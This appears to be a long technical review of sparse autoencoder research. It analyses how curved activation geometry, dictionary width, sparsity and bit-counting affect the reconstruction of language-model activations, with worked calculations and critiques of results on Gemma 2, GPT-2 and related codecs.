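Some layers of a model are much harder for SAEs to reconstruct than others, even with the same kind of encoder and the same number of active entries. One possible reason is that activations lie on curved surfaces, which sums of a few straight directions can only approximate. The error would then depend on how sharply the surface bends and on its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally.

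### Covering a circle

In the earlier example of a dictionary with evenly spaced entries around a circle, the worst-case error with eight entries and one active was 14.6%. If activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, the average squared error with m entries is

½ (1 − sin(2π/m) / (2π/m)),

which is about 0.050 for m = 8 and 0.013 for m = 16. With two active entries the error is zero, because any two neighbouring entries span the whole plane.

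The circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, but the smallest flat space that contains it has two dimensions. A dictionary can represent it either by using enough active entries to span the flat space or by covering the circle piece by piece with many entries that are rarely active. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes an SAE trained on artificial doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips. Only a group of entries could represent a whole curved surface.

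Piecewise covering gets harder as the dimension rises. If n entries divide a surface of intrinsic dimension q into n patches, the width of each patch shrinks as n^(−1/q). With one active entry per activation, the squared error falls as n^(−2/q). For the circle, where q = 1, doubling n cuts the error fourfold, as seen earlier, but with q = 20 it removes only 7% of the error.

With more active entries, each patch can have its own flat piece tangent to the surface, so the only error comes from the surface bending away from it. A tangent line to a circle of radius ρ is about r²/(2ρ) away from the circle at distance r from the point of contact. The squared error is therefore proportional to r⁴, and it falls as n^(−4/q). Sharper bending increases the error at every width but doesn't change how fast it falls. For q = 20, each doubling of n reduces the squared error by about 13%.

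The same reasoning gives the number of bits. It takes log₂ n bits to name one of n patches, and the error D is proportional to n^(−2/q), so at small errors

R(D) ≈ (q/2) log₂(1/D) + a constant.

No code for a smooth surface can improve on this growth rate. Each tenfold reduction in error takes about 1,275 more bits for white noise in 768 dimensions, but about 33 on a 20-dimensional surface. The formula can't hold for real activations all the way down to zero error, because texts of bounded length produce only finitely many activations, so their intrinsic dimension is meaningful only over some range of distances.

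### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Researchers often measure intrinsic dimension with the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TWO-NN), which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017. For each activation, it uses the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest other activations.

If activations are spread evenly over a small region of dimension q, the number within distance r of a given activation grows as r^q. Its nearest neighbour, at distance r₁, is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to the second nearest, at distance r₂, so r₂/r₁ exceeds t with probability t^(−q). The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is therefore 1/q, and the estimator takes the reciprocal of the measured average. If the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first, the dimension is about 20.

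Because the estimator uses only each point's two closest neighbours, the density and the surface need to be roughly uniform only over short distances. But in high dimensions, even the closest neighbours are far away. Halving the distance between neighbours on a 20-dimensional surface takes about a million times as many samples. The estimates are therefore too low, often by a lot. By a rough calculation, 100,000 samples of white noise in 768 dimensions would give an estimate of only about 190.

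Noise can instead raise the estimate. If activations lie close to a surface, with a little noise in every direction, the estimator measures the surface's dimension as long as the distances between neighbours are much larger than the noise. With more samples, neighbours get closer and the estimate rises towards the dimension of the noise. Repeated or nearly repeated passages lower the estimate because they make r₁ tiny and the ratio large.

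These biases matter less when comparing layers of one model, since an estimator that is always too low can still rank the layers correctly, but they matter a great deal when the estimate is used in a formula such as n^(−2/q).

### When common curved features take most of the entries

A dictionary has to represent many things, so entries that cover one curved surface are unavailable for anything else. Michaud and colleagues study this competition for entries by adapting Ari Brill's model of how neural networks divide their capacity.

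In their model, an activation is a sum of features, each of which occurs in a fraction pᵢ of activations and has its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others. A feature may be a single direction or a curved surface. Each dictionary entry serves only one feature. The total loss is therefore

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

where nᵢ is the number of entries that serve feature i and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on that feature. Training reduces to dividing n entries among the features.

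If every feature is a single direction of fixed size, a dictionary needs only one entry per feature, and the best dictionary with n entries represents the n most common features. Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), where i is the feature's rank. The loss then falls as a power law, n^(−α), even though each feature is either fully learned or not learned at all.

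Now suppose that every feature is curved and that its loss falls as nᵢ^(−β). At the best division, moving an entry from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. This condition makes the number of entries per feature proportional to

i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the number of entries per feature falls slowly with rank, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. The loss still falls as n^(−α). If β is smaller than α, the most common features receive a fixed share of the entries at any width. The loss then falls as n^(−β), and the number of features found grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)).

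With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary with a million entries would use about 300,000 of them on the most common feature and would represent only about 10,000 features. Even when only the most common feature was curved, in a simulation with β much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented only about 3 million features.

The value of β depends on the surface and the training objective. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, and the loss kept falling until the dictionary had dozens of entries. The extra entries could have lowered the loss by reducing the penalty as well as by improving reconstruction. Four evenly spaced entries can already reconstruct every point exactly with two active at a time, but the two weights add up to as much as 1.41. With eight entries, they add up to at most 1.08.

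On some other surfaces, the SAEs used thousands of entries. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs no longer covered the surface piece by piece and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues consider this arguably their most important observation. If features in real models vary similarly in strength, curved features may do little harm.

Their evidence from real SAEs is inconclusive. If many entries lie on one low-dimensional surface, each should point in nearly the same direction as its nearest neighbour. With 64 entries evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine similarity between neighbours is 0.995. They measured nearest-neighbour similarity in SAEs trained on language and vision models and found some differences between the two. They don't conclude that either kind is in the bad regime, because they don't know the features' true frequencies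 or shapes. The test would also miss surfaces of higher dimension, since a thousand entries scattered over a sphere in ten-dimensional space have a typical nearest-neighbour similarity of only about 0.8.

### Measuring every layer of Gemma 2

Zaher and colleagues compared the shape of activations with the performance of SAEs at every layer of two models. They used 844 of the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, 312 for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They divided the squared error on each token by the squared length of its activation, then averaged the results after dropping the top 5% and bottom 5%.

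In both models the error rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle, dips, and rises sharply at the end. A higher k lowers the whole curve but leaves its shape nearly unchanged.

The analysis has two stages. In the first, Zaher and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law at each layer, with the same dependence on width and sparsity as the GPT-4 law but no floor:

ln L = a + b ln n + c ln k + g (ln n)(ln k).

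The width exponent at a given k is −(b + g ln k). They mainly used the exponent at k = 50. An exponent of 0.15, for example, means that doubling the width removes about 10% of the error.

They left out the floor because most layers have comparable dictionaries at only two widths, 16K and 65K entries in the smaller model and 16K and 128K in the larger. They checked the fits against a straight line between the two widths, which agreed with the fitted exponent to within 0.01 at every layer, but the line depends on the same two points as the fit.

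In the second stage, they used linear regression to predict each layer's exponent from four measures of its activations:

- Intrinsic dimension is the TWO-NN estimate, averaged over groups of 100 neighbours and then over the layer.
- Multi-scale curvature is based on a flat fit to the activations near a given one. It is the increase in the share of variance that the fit misses when the neighbourhood grows from 30 activations to 200.
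- Tangent variation is the amount by which the best flat fit rotates between an activation and its close neighbours.
- Heterogeneity is the variation in estimated dimension within a neighbourhood.

Intrinsic dimension and heterogeneity peak in the middle layers and then decline. Curvature and tangent variation rise through the early layers and stay high.

### Predicting the exponent from geometry

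Multi-scale curvature was the best single predictor of a layer's exponent. When Zaher and colleagues predicted each layer's exponent from a fit to the other layers, curvature alone gave an R² of 0.98 in the 2B model and 0.87 in the 9B model. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. More curved layers had lower exponents, so their SAEs gained less from extra width.

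Leaving out one layer is a weak test because the exponents of adjacent layers are highly correlated (0.96 in the 2B model and 0.99 in the 9B model), so any quantity that changes smoothly with depth would do well. A harder test divides each model into four blocks of consecutive layers and predicts each block from the others, leaving out the layers next to it. The table compares the results with predictions based only on a layer's position in the model.

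| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
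| All four measures | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Depth fits the exponents slightly better than dimension and curvature together when all layers are available. On unseen blocks, depth fails to predict the exponents, while dimension and curvature still predict them well. The relationship also carries over between models. A regression on curvature alone predicted the 9B exponents with an R² of 0.92 when fitted to the 2B model, and the 2B exponents with an R² of 0.97 when fitted to the 9B model.

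Part of this advantage comes from the choice of baselines. Polynomials and splines often extrapolate badly, and predicting a held-out block at the beginning or end of a model requires extrapolation in depth. The geometric measures at those depths can still fall within the range used for fitting. Zaher and colleagues found that neither geometry nor a smooth trend with depth could predict what remained after they removed the effect of the other. To test for coincidence, they shifted one profile along the layers relative to the other. The true alignment did better than every shifted one, but there were so few possible shifts that the smallest attainable p-values were 0.038 and 0.024.

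The four measures are also strongly correlated with one another. Multi-scale curvature and tangent variation have a correlation of 0.98, so the data can't show which of them matters.

Another problem with the name "curvature" is that the multi-scale measure can be positive on perfectly flat data. Thirty neighbours can vary along at most 30 directions, so the best 20 directions must capture at least two-thirds of their variance. With 200 neighbours, the guaranteed share drops to a tenth. If flat activations vary in many more directions than the fit allows, the fit misses a larger share of their variance as the number of neighbours grows. This could easily happen in practice, because Zaher and colleagues set the number of directions in the fit from the TWO-NN estimate, which tends to be too low in high dimensions. A sparse sum of straight directions could also look curved, because a larger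 neighbourhood includes activations with different active directions.

The regression is therefore good evidence that the structure of nearby activations predicts how much extra width helps, but weaker evidence that bending is the cause.

### Fitted floors at six layers

Only layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model have enough widths to fit a floor. Zaher and colleagues fitted the full law to these six layers, including a floor that depends on k. Within each model, layers with higher intrinsic dimension and higher measured curvature had higher floors, and the order of the layers was the same at every k they plotted.

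With three layers per model, a random ordering would match the geometric one a sixth of the time for one model and 1 time in 36 for both. The result therefore fits the hypothesis but does not strongly support it.

The fitted floors also depend on which data points were included. Zaher and colleagues removed points where the error rose with width or began to fall faster with width. They kept 193 of 212 combinations of layer, width and sparsity, and most of the discarded ones came from the two largest widths, which are the most informative about a floor. A law with a floor can't produce an error that falls faster and faster, so removing such points makes the remaining data look more like that law.

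They also tested three other formulas, including a sum of two power laws with no floor. The formula with a floor scored best at five of the six layers on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. But two power laws can match a floor to within 0.001 over a hundredfold range of widths, as in the earlier example, and then the formula with a floor scores better because it has fewer parameters.

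Unequal training adds to the problem. Google trained dictionaries of up to 16K entries on 4 billion tokens, those from 32K to 524K on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. If the tokens needed for convergence grow as n^0.65, as they did on GPT-4, and 4 billion are enough for 16K entries, a dictionary of 128K needs about 15 billion and one of a million about 60 billion. The wider dictionaries thus stopped further from their best error, which lowers the measured exponents and can raise the fitted floors. If dictionaries also need more training on layers with more complicated geometry, undertraining could explain some of the relationship with geometry.

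Zaher and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect an error floor. The k active entries span a flat piece, and a curved surface departs from it by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared distance from the point of contact. They argue that this error remains even with infinitely many entries. In the abstract of an earlier version, they wrote that any sparse linear approximation of a curved surface "must leave behind" such an error, but in the current abstract they write that it "can".

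The weaker wording is right because, as Shi and colleagues noted, a wider dictionary can use smaller flat pieces. The error from bending then goes to zero as n^(−4/q). For a surface of 50 dimensions, doubling the width removes only about 5% of this error, so the error can look like a floor over a few widths.

### Surfaces with known dimension and curvature

Because dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could set each separately. Each surface started as a flat piece of between 4 and 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. They bent all but 13 of the surfaces by adding 256 random cosine waves to each, and the size of the waves set the curvature.

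They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and widths from 256 to 4,096 on each surface, using fresh samples at every step and the same stopping rule for every width, which avoids the unequal training budgets of Gemma Scope. They left surfaces with six or fewer dimensions out of the regressions. To a second-order approximation, a surface with q dimensions can bend in at most q(q + 1)/2 further directions. A six-dimensional surface therefore spans at most 6 + 21 = 27 directions, which 32 active entries can cover.

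On the 113 curved surfaces that remained, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error at the largest width, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation and dimension alone explained 23%. At that width, the flat surfaces had errors below 0.00002, while the least curved of the others had errors between 0.0006 and 0.004.

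These results show that curvature alone can make reconstruction worse, but they don't show that the error has a floor. If the error is roughly the squared curvature times n^(−4/q), dimension determines the rate and curvature determines how much error is left at any given width, as in the experiment, but the error still goes to zero as the width grows. Zaher and colleagues therefore describe the error at 4,096 entries only as a stand-in for the floor.

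The experiment also seems to conflict with the Gemma results, where measured curvature predicted the rate better than dimension did. The proposed explanation is that the Gemma exponents come from fits without a floor. A layer with a high floor has a flatter curve, so anything that raises the floor also lowers the fitted exponent. This effect can be large. At k = 50, the GPT-4 law has an exponent of 0.181 for the part of the error that width can remove, but the exponent would be only about 0.10 if measured from the total error at 16K and 128K entries.

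Another explanation is that the curvature measure in Gemma partly reflects dimension or noise. The regressions on artificial surfaces could have tested this, but they used the surfaces' true dimensions and wave sizes instead of estimates from nearby points.

### Comparison with white Gaussian vectors

Gemma's exponents also show how far its activations are from pure noise. For white Gaussian vectors, the lower bound on the error falls as a power of dictionary width, with exponent 2k/(d − k). At k = 50, this exponent is about 0.044 in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, and about 0.028 in 3,584 dimensions, the size of the 9B model's.

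The measured exponents are several times larger. In both models the exponent peaks about five-sixths of the way through the layers, where it is within roughly 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181 at the same relative depth. Zaher and colleagues compare a Gemma exponent for the total error with a GPT-4 exponent for the removable part only, though they see the match as a sign that the models are similar. The table uses the total error throughout, measured between 16K and 128K entries for the last two rows.

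| Vectors | Dimensions | Active entries | Width exponent | Error removed when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian, lower bound | 2,304 | 50 | 0.044 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, five-sixths of the way through | 2,304 | 50 | about 0.15 | 10% |
| White Gaussian, lower bound | 3,584 | 50 | 0.028 | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, five-sixths of the way through | 3,584 | 50 | about 0.15 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, from Engels and colleagues' fit | 3,584 | about 60 | about 0.10 | 7% |
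| GPT-4, from Gao and colleagues' fit | – | 50 | about 0.10 | 7% |

On this basis, widening the dictionary helps more near the end of the Gemma models than in GPT-4, even though the widest Gemma dictionaries had too little training.

The contrast with noise is probably even greater than the table shows, because the Gemma exponents come from trained SAEs, and on noise the error of trained SAEs falls only about half as fast as the lower bound.

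Unequal variances explain only part of the difference. If the jth largest variance of a 2,304-dimensional Gaussian is proportional to 1/j, the corresponding bound has an exponent of about 0.06 for a dictionary of 16K entries. The exponent would reach 0.15 if the Gaussian's variance were spread evenly over only about 720 dimensions. Sparse sums of straight directions could produce the same exponent, and so could curved surfaces of low dimension.

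## How many bits a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder spends on one activation

Because a wider dictionary needs more bits to name each active entry, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose comparing SAEs by bits instead of k. They start from the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to communicate. In their version, a researcher sets the largest acceptable error, then picks the SAE with the shortest code among those within it. The error can be the squared error or how much worse the model's predictions get when reconstructions replace its activations.

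### The dictionary and the weights

The sender transmits the decoder once and the weights z for every activation. For their main example, Ayonrinde and colleagues use an SAE for GPT-2 small that Joseph Bloom trained and released. Its decoder is a dictionary of about 25,000 entries with 768 coordinates each, which takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. Spread over 300 million activations, roughly the number Bloom trained on, the dictionary adds less than half a bit per activation. With only 100,000 activations, it would add about 1,340 bits to each and nearly double the length of the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume enough data to ignore the dictionary's bits.

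That leaves the weights, which take at most about k(B + log₂ n) bits by the formula given earlier.

### The published count

Bloom's SAE for layer 8 has 65 active entries on average and explains 93% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits per weight, which is 8-bit precision without the sign bit, since these weights are never negative. Encoding one activation then takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits.

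They compare this with two extremes. The first has no dictionary and simply sends all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each, for a total of 5,376 bits. (Coordinates can be negative, so the sign bit should really count here, which makes it 6,144.)

The other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible activation, so that k = 1. They count every possible passage of 128 tokens as a separate entry, and naming one takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. Adding 7 bits for the weight gives 2,006, but the published figure is 13,993. When a reader of the forum version asked about this, one of the authors replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, and that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE needs. The forum version still gives 13,993.

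The correction reduces the SAE's advantage over a lookup table from a factor of ten to a factor of 1.4. A lookup table also needs entries only for activations that are in the data. For 300 million activations, the label would take 28 bits and the whole code 35, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. But each entry would then be used for only one activation, so the dictionary would add more than 5,000 bits per activation. This rules out the lookup table, whereas an SAE's dictionary adds a negligible number of bits per activation on a large dataset.

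Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the SAE loses 7% of the variance while the two extremes lose almost nothing. The dense code could be much shorter with the same error. If the coordinates were Gaussian, optimally rounding each one to three bits would take 2,304 bits and leave an error of 3.5%.

### Leaving out the order of the entries

The published formula gives each active entry a 14.6-bit label, or 950 bits for all 65. About 302 of those bits specify the order of the entries, which doesn't matter. Specifying only which entries are active takes log₂ C(25,000, 65), or 648 bits after rounding up. Adding 455 bits for the weights brings the total to 1,103 bits.

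The sender can save almost as much while coding every entry separately. The code records a yes or no for each of the 25,000 entries, compressed using the fact that nearly all the answers are no. If all entries are equally common, this takes about 652 bits.

Unequal frequencies would reduce the number of bits further, as one author points out in the same discussion. If frequency fell as 1/rank, the yes-or-no answers would take about 420 bits and the whole code about 875. These figures are calculated from assumed frequencies, not measured on Bloom's SAE.

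### How the count compares with other codes

No source in 768 dimensions requires more bits for a 7% error than white Gaussian noise with the same total variance, which requires 384 log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits. The published count for the SAE is only 5% below this ceiling, and the count without the order is 25% below it.

Using fewer bits than this ceiling is weak evidence that the SAE is efficient, because the ceiling doesn't account for any structure in the activations, including their unequal variances. If the variance of the jth principal component fell as 1/j, the Gaussian calculation would give about 929 bits. A simple code that rounded each component separately, with no sparse dictionary, would need at most about 195 bits more. Its total of roughly 1,125 bits would be about the same as the SAE's 1,103.

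Sending the text instead is shorter still, at about 630 bits for a 128-token passage.

| Code or limit | Bits per activation | Error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates at 7 bits | 5,376 | close to 0 | Ayonrinde and colleagues |
| One entry per possible passage, corrected | 2,006 | close to 0 | calculation |
| Ceiling for any 768-dimensional source | 1,473 | 7% | calculation |
| SAE, with entries in order | 1,405 | 7% | Ayonrinde and colleagues |
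| Rounded principal components, 1/j variances | up to 1,125 | 7% | calculation |
| SAE, without the order | 1,103 | 7% | calculation |
| Gaussian limit, 1/j variances | 929 | 7% | calculation |
| Text of 128 tokens | about 630 | 0 | calculation |

SAE codes are therefore not clearly efficient in bits. One likely reason is that this SAE's dictionary already misses 7% of the variance, so the weights have to be precise enough to add almost no further error. An SAE with a smaller reconstruction error and coarser weights might reach the same 7% total error with fewer bits.

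A reader of the forum post also asked whether the error curves of two SAEs might cross, so that one is better at a low bit rate and the other at a high one. The authors expected this to happen when every weight gets the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously.

### The shortest code for handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to find the SAE with the shortest code. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities directly on the images, not on a network's activations, and compared them at the same mean squared error of about 0.015. Rounding the weights to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001.

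Narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small pieces of strokes, or patterns resembling principal components. Their codes were long because there were many weights to send. Very wide dictionaries with few active entries learned nearly whole digits, much like training samples, and their codes were long because of the labels. The dictionary with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its entries were longer line segments that could appear in several digits.

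This supports the idea that counting bits discourages both extremes, whereas minimising k favours the memorised digits. But the researchers judged the entries by looking at them, and strokes are unusually obvious parts of a digit. Language model activations have no equally clear parts to check the entries against.

### When fewer active entries cost more bits

In the earlier example of two unrelated concepts, A and B, a third entry for "both" lowered k but lengthened the code. The extra entry saves bits only if A and B are correlated strongly enough, and the threshold depends on how common they are. The correlation must exceed about 0.53 when each is present half the time, but only about 0.16 when each is present 10% of the time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a rough rule that the extra entry lengthens the code when the correlation is below the frequency of A.

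They consider some splitting useful because it adds directions that the smaller dictionary had not represented well. For example, as one Anthropic dictionary grew, separate entries for topics such as quantifiers and category theory replaced a general entry for mathematical terminology. They contrast this with a case where dozens of entries all stood for the letter P in different contexts. Recombining directions already in the dictionary can lower k without improving the reconstruction, and it uses up entries that could have represented something new.

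Hierarchies produce a similar conflict. Suppose half of all activations involve an animal, and half of those involve a bird. An ordinary SAE can use one entry for "bird" and one for "other animal", which gives an average of 0.5 active entries and a code of 1.62 bits. A hierarchical code can first record whether there is an animal and, if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes only 1.5 bits but raises the average to 0.75 active entries. The hierarchical code is never longer than the ordinary one, whatever the frequencies, but minimising k always favours the ordinary one.

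Block-sparse designs also save bits because one label covers a whole block. *Structuring Sparsity* found that three such designs described the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, in fewer bits than SAEs did. The concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

### Using the total weight as the rate

Another option is to measure the rate by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, define

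R(D) = min E(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|), subject to an average squared error of at most D.

They treat an entry's share of the total weight as a measure of how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Counting active entries would ignore the size of the weights, and squaring the weights would give the largest ones too much influence.

Their aim is to measure superposition, not to compress activations. They calculate each entry's share of the total weight over a dataset, take the entropy H of those shares in natural units, and call e^H the number of effective features. If all entries have equal shares, this is simply the number of entries. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 entries were active at some point, but the paper's text reports only 5,600 effective features. (A figure caption gives 10,000.)

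The L1 norm is convenient for training, but it doesn't measure bits. Doubling the length of every dictionary entry and halving every weight leaves the reconstructions unchanged but halves this "rate". Fixing the length of every entry at one removes that problem, but the norm is still in the units of the activations.

It also has the same weakness as k when the width is unlimited. In the toy example at the start, the SAE rebuilt (3, 2, 0) from two entries with weights 1.5 and 2.5, a total of 4. A single entry pointing in the direction of (3, 2, 0) would need a weight of only 3.61. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses this argument to show that a sufficiently wide dictionary can minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty with one entry per data point. Points on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share an entry, so the narrowest optimal dictionary may have fewer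 entries than there are data points. On cross-shaped data, an optimal dictionary needed only four active entries in total, one for each arm.

Suppose all activations and dictionary entries have length one and there is no offset. With unlimited width, the smallest average total weight that allows an error of D is 1 − √D. This is 0.74 for an error of 7%, whether the activations point in every direction in 768 dimensions or all point the same way. A rate-distortion curve based on the L1 measure is therefore the same for a complicated source as for a trivial one, unless something else limits the width.

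In practice, training may not reach this extreme. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs on small networks that had learned three simple parity tasks, and varied the dictionary's width from 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons. The number of effective features levelled off when the penalty was strong enough, but kept growing at every width they tested when the penalty was weakest. They attribute this growth to feature splitting.

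### Which measure reflects the difficulty of an explanation

The three measures can rank reconstructions of the same activation differently. Take three entries, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (1, 1). Both a + b and 0.25a + 1.25c reconstruct it exactly with two active entries, so k is the same for both. The second has the lower L1 norm, 1.5 instead of 2. If a and b are each active on a quarter of activations and c on one in a thousand, identifying the entries takes about 4 bits for the first and 12 for the second. The first would then take fewer bits in total, unless its weights took many more bits to send.

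A short code isn't necessarily easy to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity: a reader can understand each entry separately and combine the explanations to understand the whole activation. Without it, the reader might have to consider how each entry interacts with the others. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has about 312 million pairs, and people can hold only a few concepts in mind at once.

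The requirement means that the length of the code in bits has to be the sum of the lengths of its individual entries. It also rules out powerful nonlinear decoders that might reconstruct activations from fewer bits, because the meaning of one number in such a code could depend on all the others. Tree-shaped codes like the one for animals and birds are still allowed, because a reader can follow each tree on its own.

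Even with this requirement, the number of bits may not match the effort of reading an explanation. In the GPT-2 example, 455 of the 1,103 bits specify exact weights, but a reader may only want to know which entries are strongly active. Common entries have short codes, but their explanations can take as long to read as those of rare ones. For someone reading about one activation, the number of active entries, 65, may be a better measure of effort than the 1,103 bits.

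For someone trying to understand the whole model, k leaves out too much because it ignores the work of interpreting every entry in the dictionary. It therefore favours a dictionary of millions of narrow entries over a smaller one with reusable parts. Counting bits penalises the larger dictionary for its longer labels, but only slightly, since doubling the width adds about one bit per active entry. The number of bits needed to describe the dictionary itself better reflects the work of interpreting it, but Ayonrinde and colleagues drop that term when there is plenty of data.

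In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also treat explanation as a rate-distortion problem, in which they seek the simplest explanation that is faithful enough. They argue that complexity has no universal measure because it depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and ability to compute. A beginner may need several sentences of explanation for a label that a specialist understands at once. Counting bits can show which of two codes is shorter for an agreed receiver, but researchers would need to test people to find out which is easier to understand.

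## Coders that are not sparse dictionaries

An SAE's decoder can only add up a few fixed directions. The best code without this restriction needs at most as many bits for the same error, so comparing an SAE with a good unrestricted code would show how many extra bits the sparse form requires. Researchers have recently built two kinds of unrestricted code for language models. One is a neural compressor for activations sent between devices, and the other encodes an activation as a written paragraph and reconstructs it from the text. Both achieve low rates, but they were evaluated with different error measures, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

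### A learned codec for GPT-2

De Andrade and colleagues wanted to split a language model between two devices. One device runs the first few blocks (layers) of GPT-2 small and sends the resulting activations to the other, which runs the remaining blocks. At 16 bits per coordinate, each token's activation takes 12,288 bits.

Their codec's quantiser first rounds each of the 768 coordinates to the nearest integer. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training treats it as if it did nothing. An entropy model then assigns a probability to every possible integer, and an integer with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to send. If a coordinate has a 99% probability of being zero, sending a zero takes 0.014 bits, so 768 integers can fit into far fewer than 768 bits.

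The sender first transmits a 24-integer summary of each activation to make good predictions possible. A small transformer takes the summaries for the current token and all earlier ones, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each coordinate. The probability of an integer is the share of that Gaussian lying within half a unit of it.

Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (bits for the coordinates + bits for the summary),

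where the prediction loss is GPT-2's usual loss for predicting the next token. No term in this formula compares the rounded activation with an original. The next table gives results for their best entropy model.

| Activations sent after block | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156 | 20.64 |
| 3 | 133 | 21.35 |
| 6 | 356 | 20.89 |
| 6 | 217 | 22.30 |
| 9 | 433 | 20.97 |
| 9 | 292 | 22.30 |
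| Any, uncompressed | 12,288 | 20.71 |

After block 3, about 150 bits per token are enough to match the uncompressed model's perplexity. This rate comes from the entropy model's probabilities. In a timing test, apparently on the same model, an actual coder produced 206 bits per token.

But De Andrade and colleagues trained the transformer behind these figures from scratch together with the codec, with a light penalty on bits at first and a heavier one later, so its activations are not those of the ordinary GPT-2. The early blocks could learn to produce activations that take few bits to send, and the later blocks could learn to use them. The result shows that a model of this size can predict text well with only 150 bits per token passing from block 3 to block 4, but not that the frozen activations that SAEs explain could be compressed that far.

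In the timing test, Zstandard, a general-purpose file compressor, only reduced the ordinary GPT-2's activations from 12,288 bits to 11,852, but it reduced those of the codec-trained model to 2,231. Part of this difference must come from rounding to integers, since the ordinary activations were 16-bit floating-point numbers.

The codec also uses earlier tokens to predict the current activation, whereas an SAE encodes each activation separately. When earlier tokens are available, 150 bits is far above the minimum, because a receiver that also has the whole model could rebuild the activation from the current token, which takes at most 15.6 bits to send.

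### Why deeper layers took more bits

At a perplexity of 22.30, the codec needed 217 bits after block 6 and 292 after block 9, although an ideal code would need no more bits for the deeper layer. De Andrade and colleagues attribute the increase to the limits of their entropy models. The lowest rate that any family of entropy models can achieve is the true entropy plus a gap caused by imperfect predictions. This gap can grow with depth even though the true entropy cannot.

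One cause is that the spread of the activations, measured by the product of the covariance eigenvalues, grows with depth. If a layer doubles every coordinate, it adds no information, but the rounded values spread over twice as many integers. A Gaussian entropy model then needs about one more bit for each coordinate whose values already covered several integers. De Andrade and colleagues found the same growth in a transformer that classifies images. In ResNet 34, a convolutional image classifier, both the eigenvalue product and the rate fell with depth.

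Another cause is that the entropy model must learn its predictions from a finite sample. De Andrade and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that gets worse as the activations become more complex by a standard measure from learning theory. They use this bound to explain why their simplest entropy model did best. A more powerful model, which took the previously decoded activations as direct input, needed about 20% more bits at equal perplexity, although in principle it could have matched the simplest model by ignoring the extra input.

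The rate correlated with the covariance measure at 0.96 on average, and with the complexity measure at 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the published tables list only three depths for each network, and any two quantities that rise steadily with depth will be strongly correlated. The failure of the more powerful entropy model suggests that better training could lower these rates further.

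### Passing an activation through a written explanation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary with English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study, which itself stays frozen. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. Like an SAE, it sees only that activation. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the layer the activation came from, and predicts the activation from the description.

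Training starts with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would need to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to map the lists back to activations. After this stage, the pair typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in activations scaled to length one.

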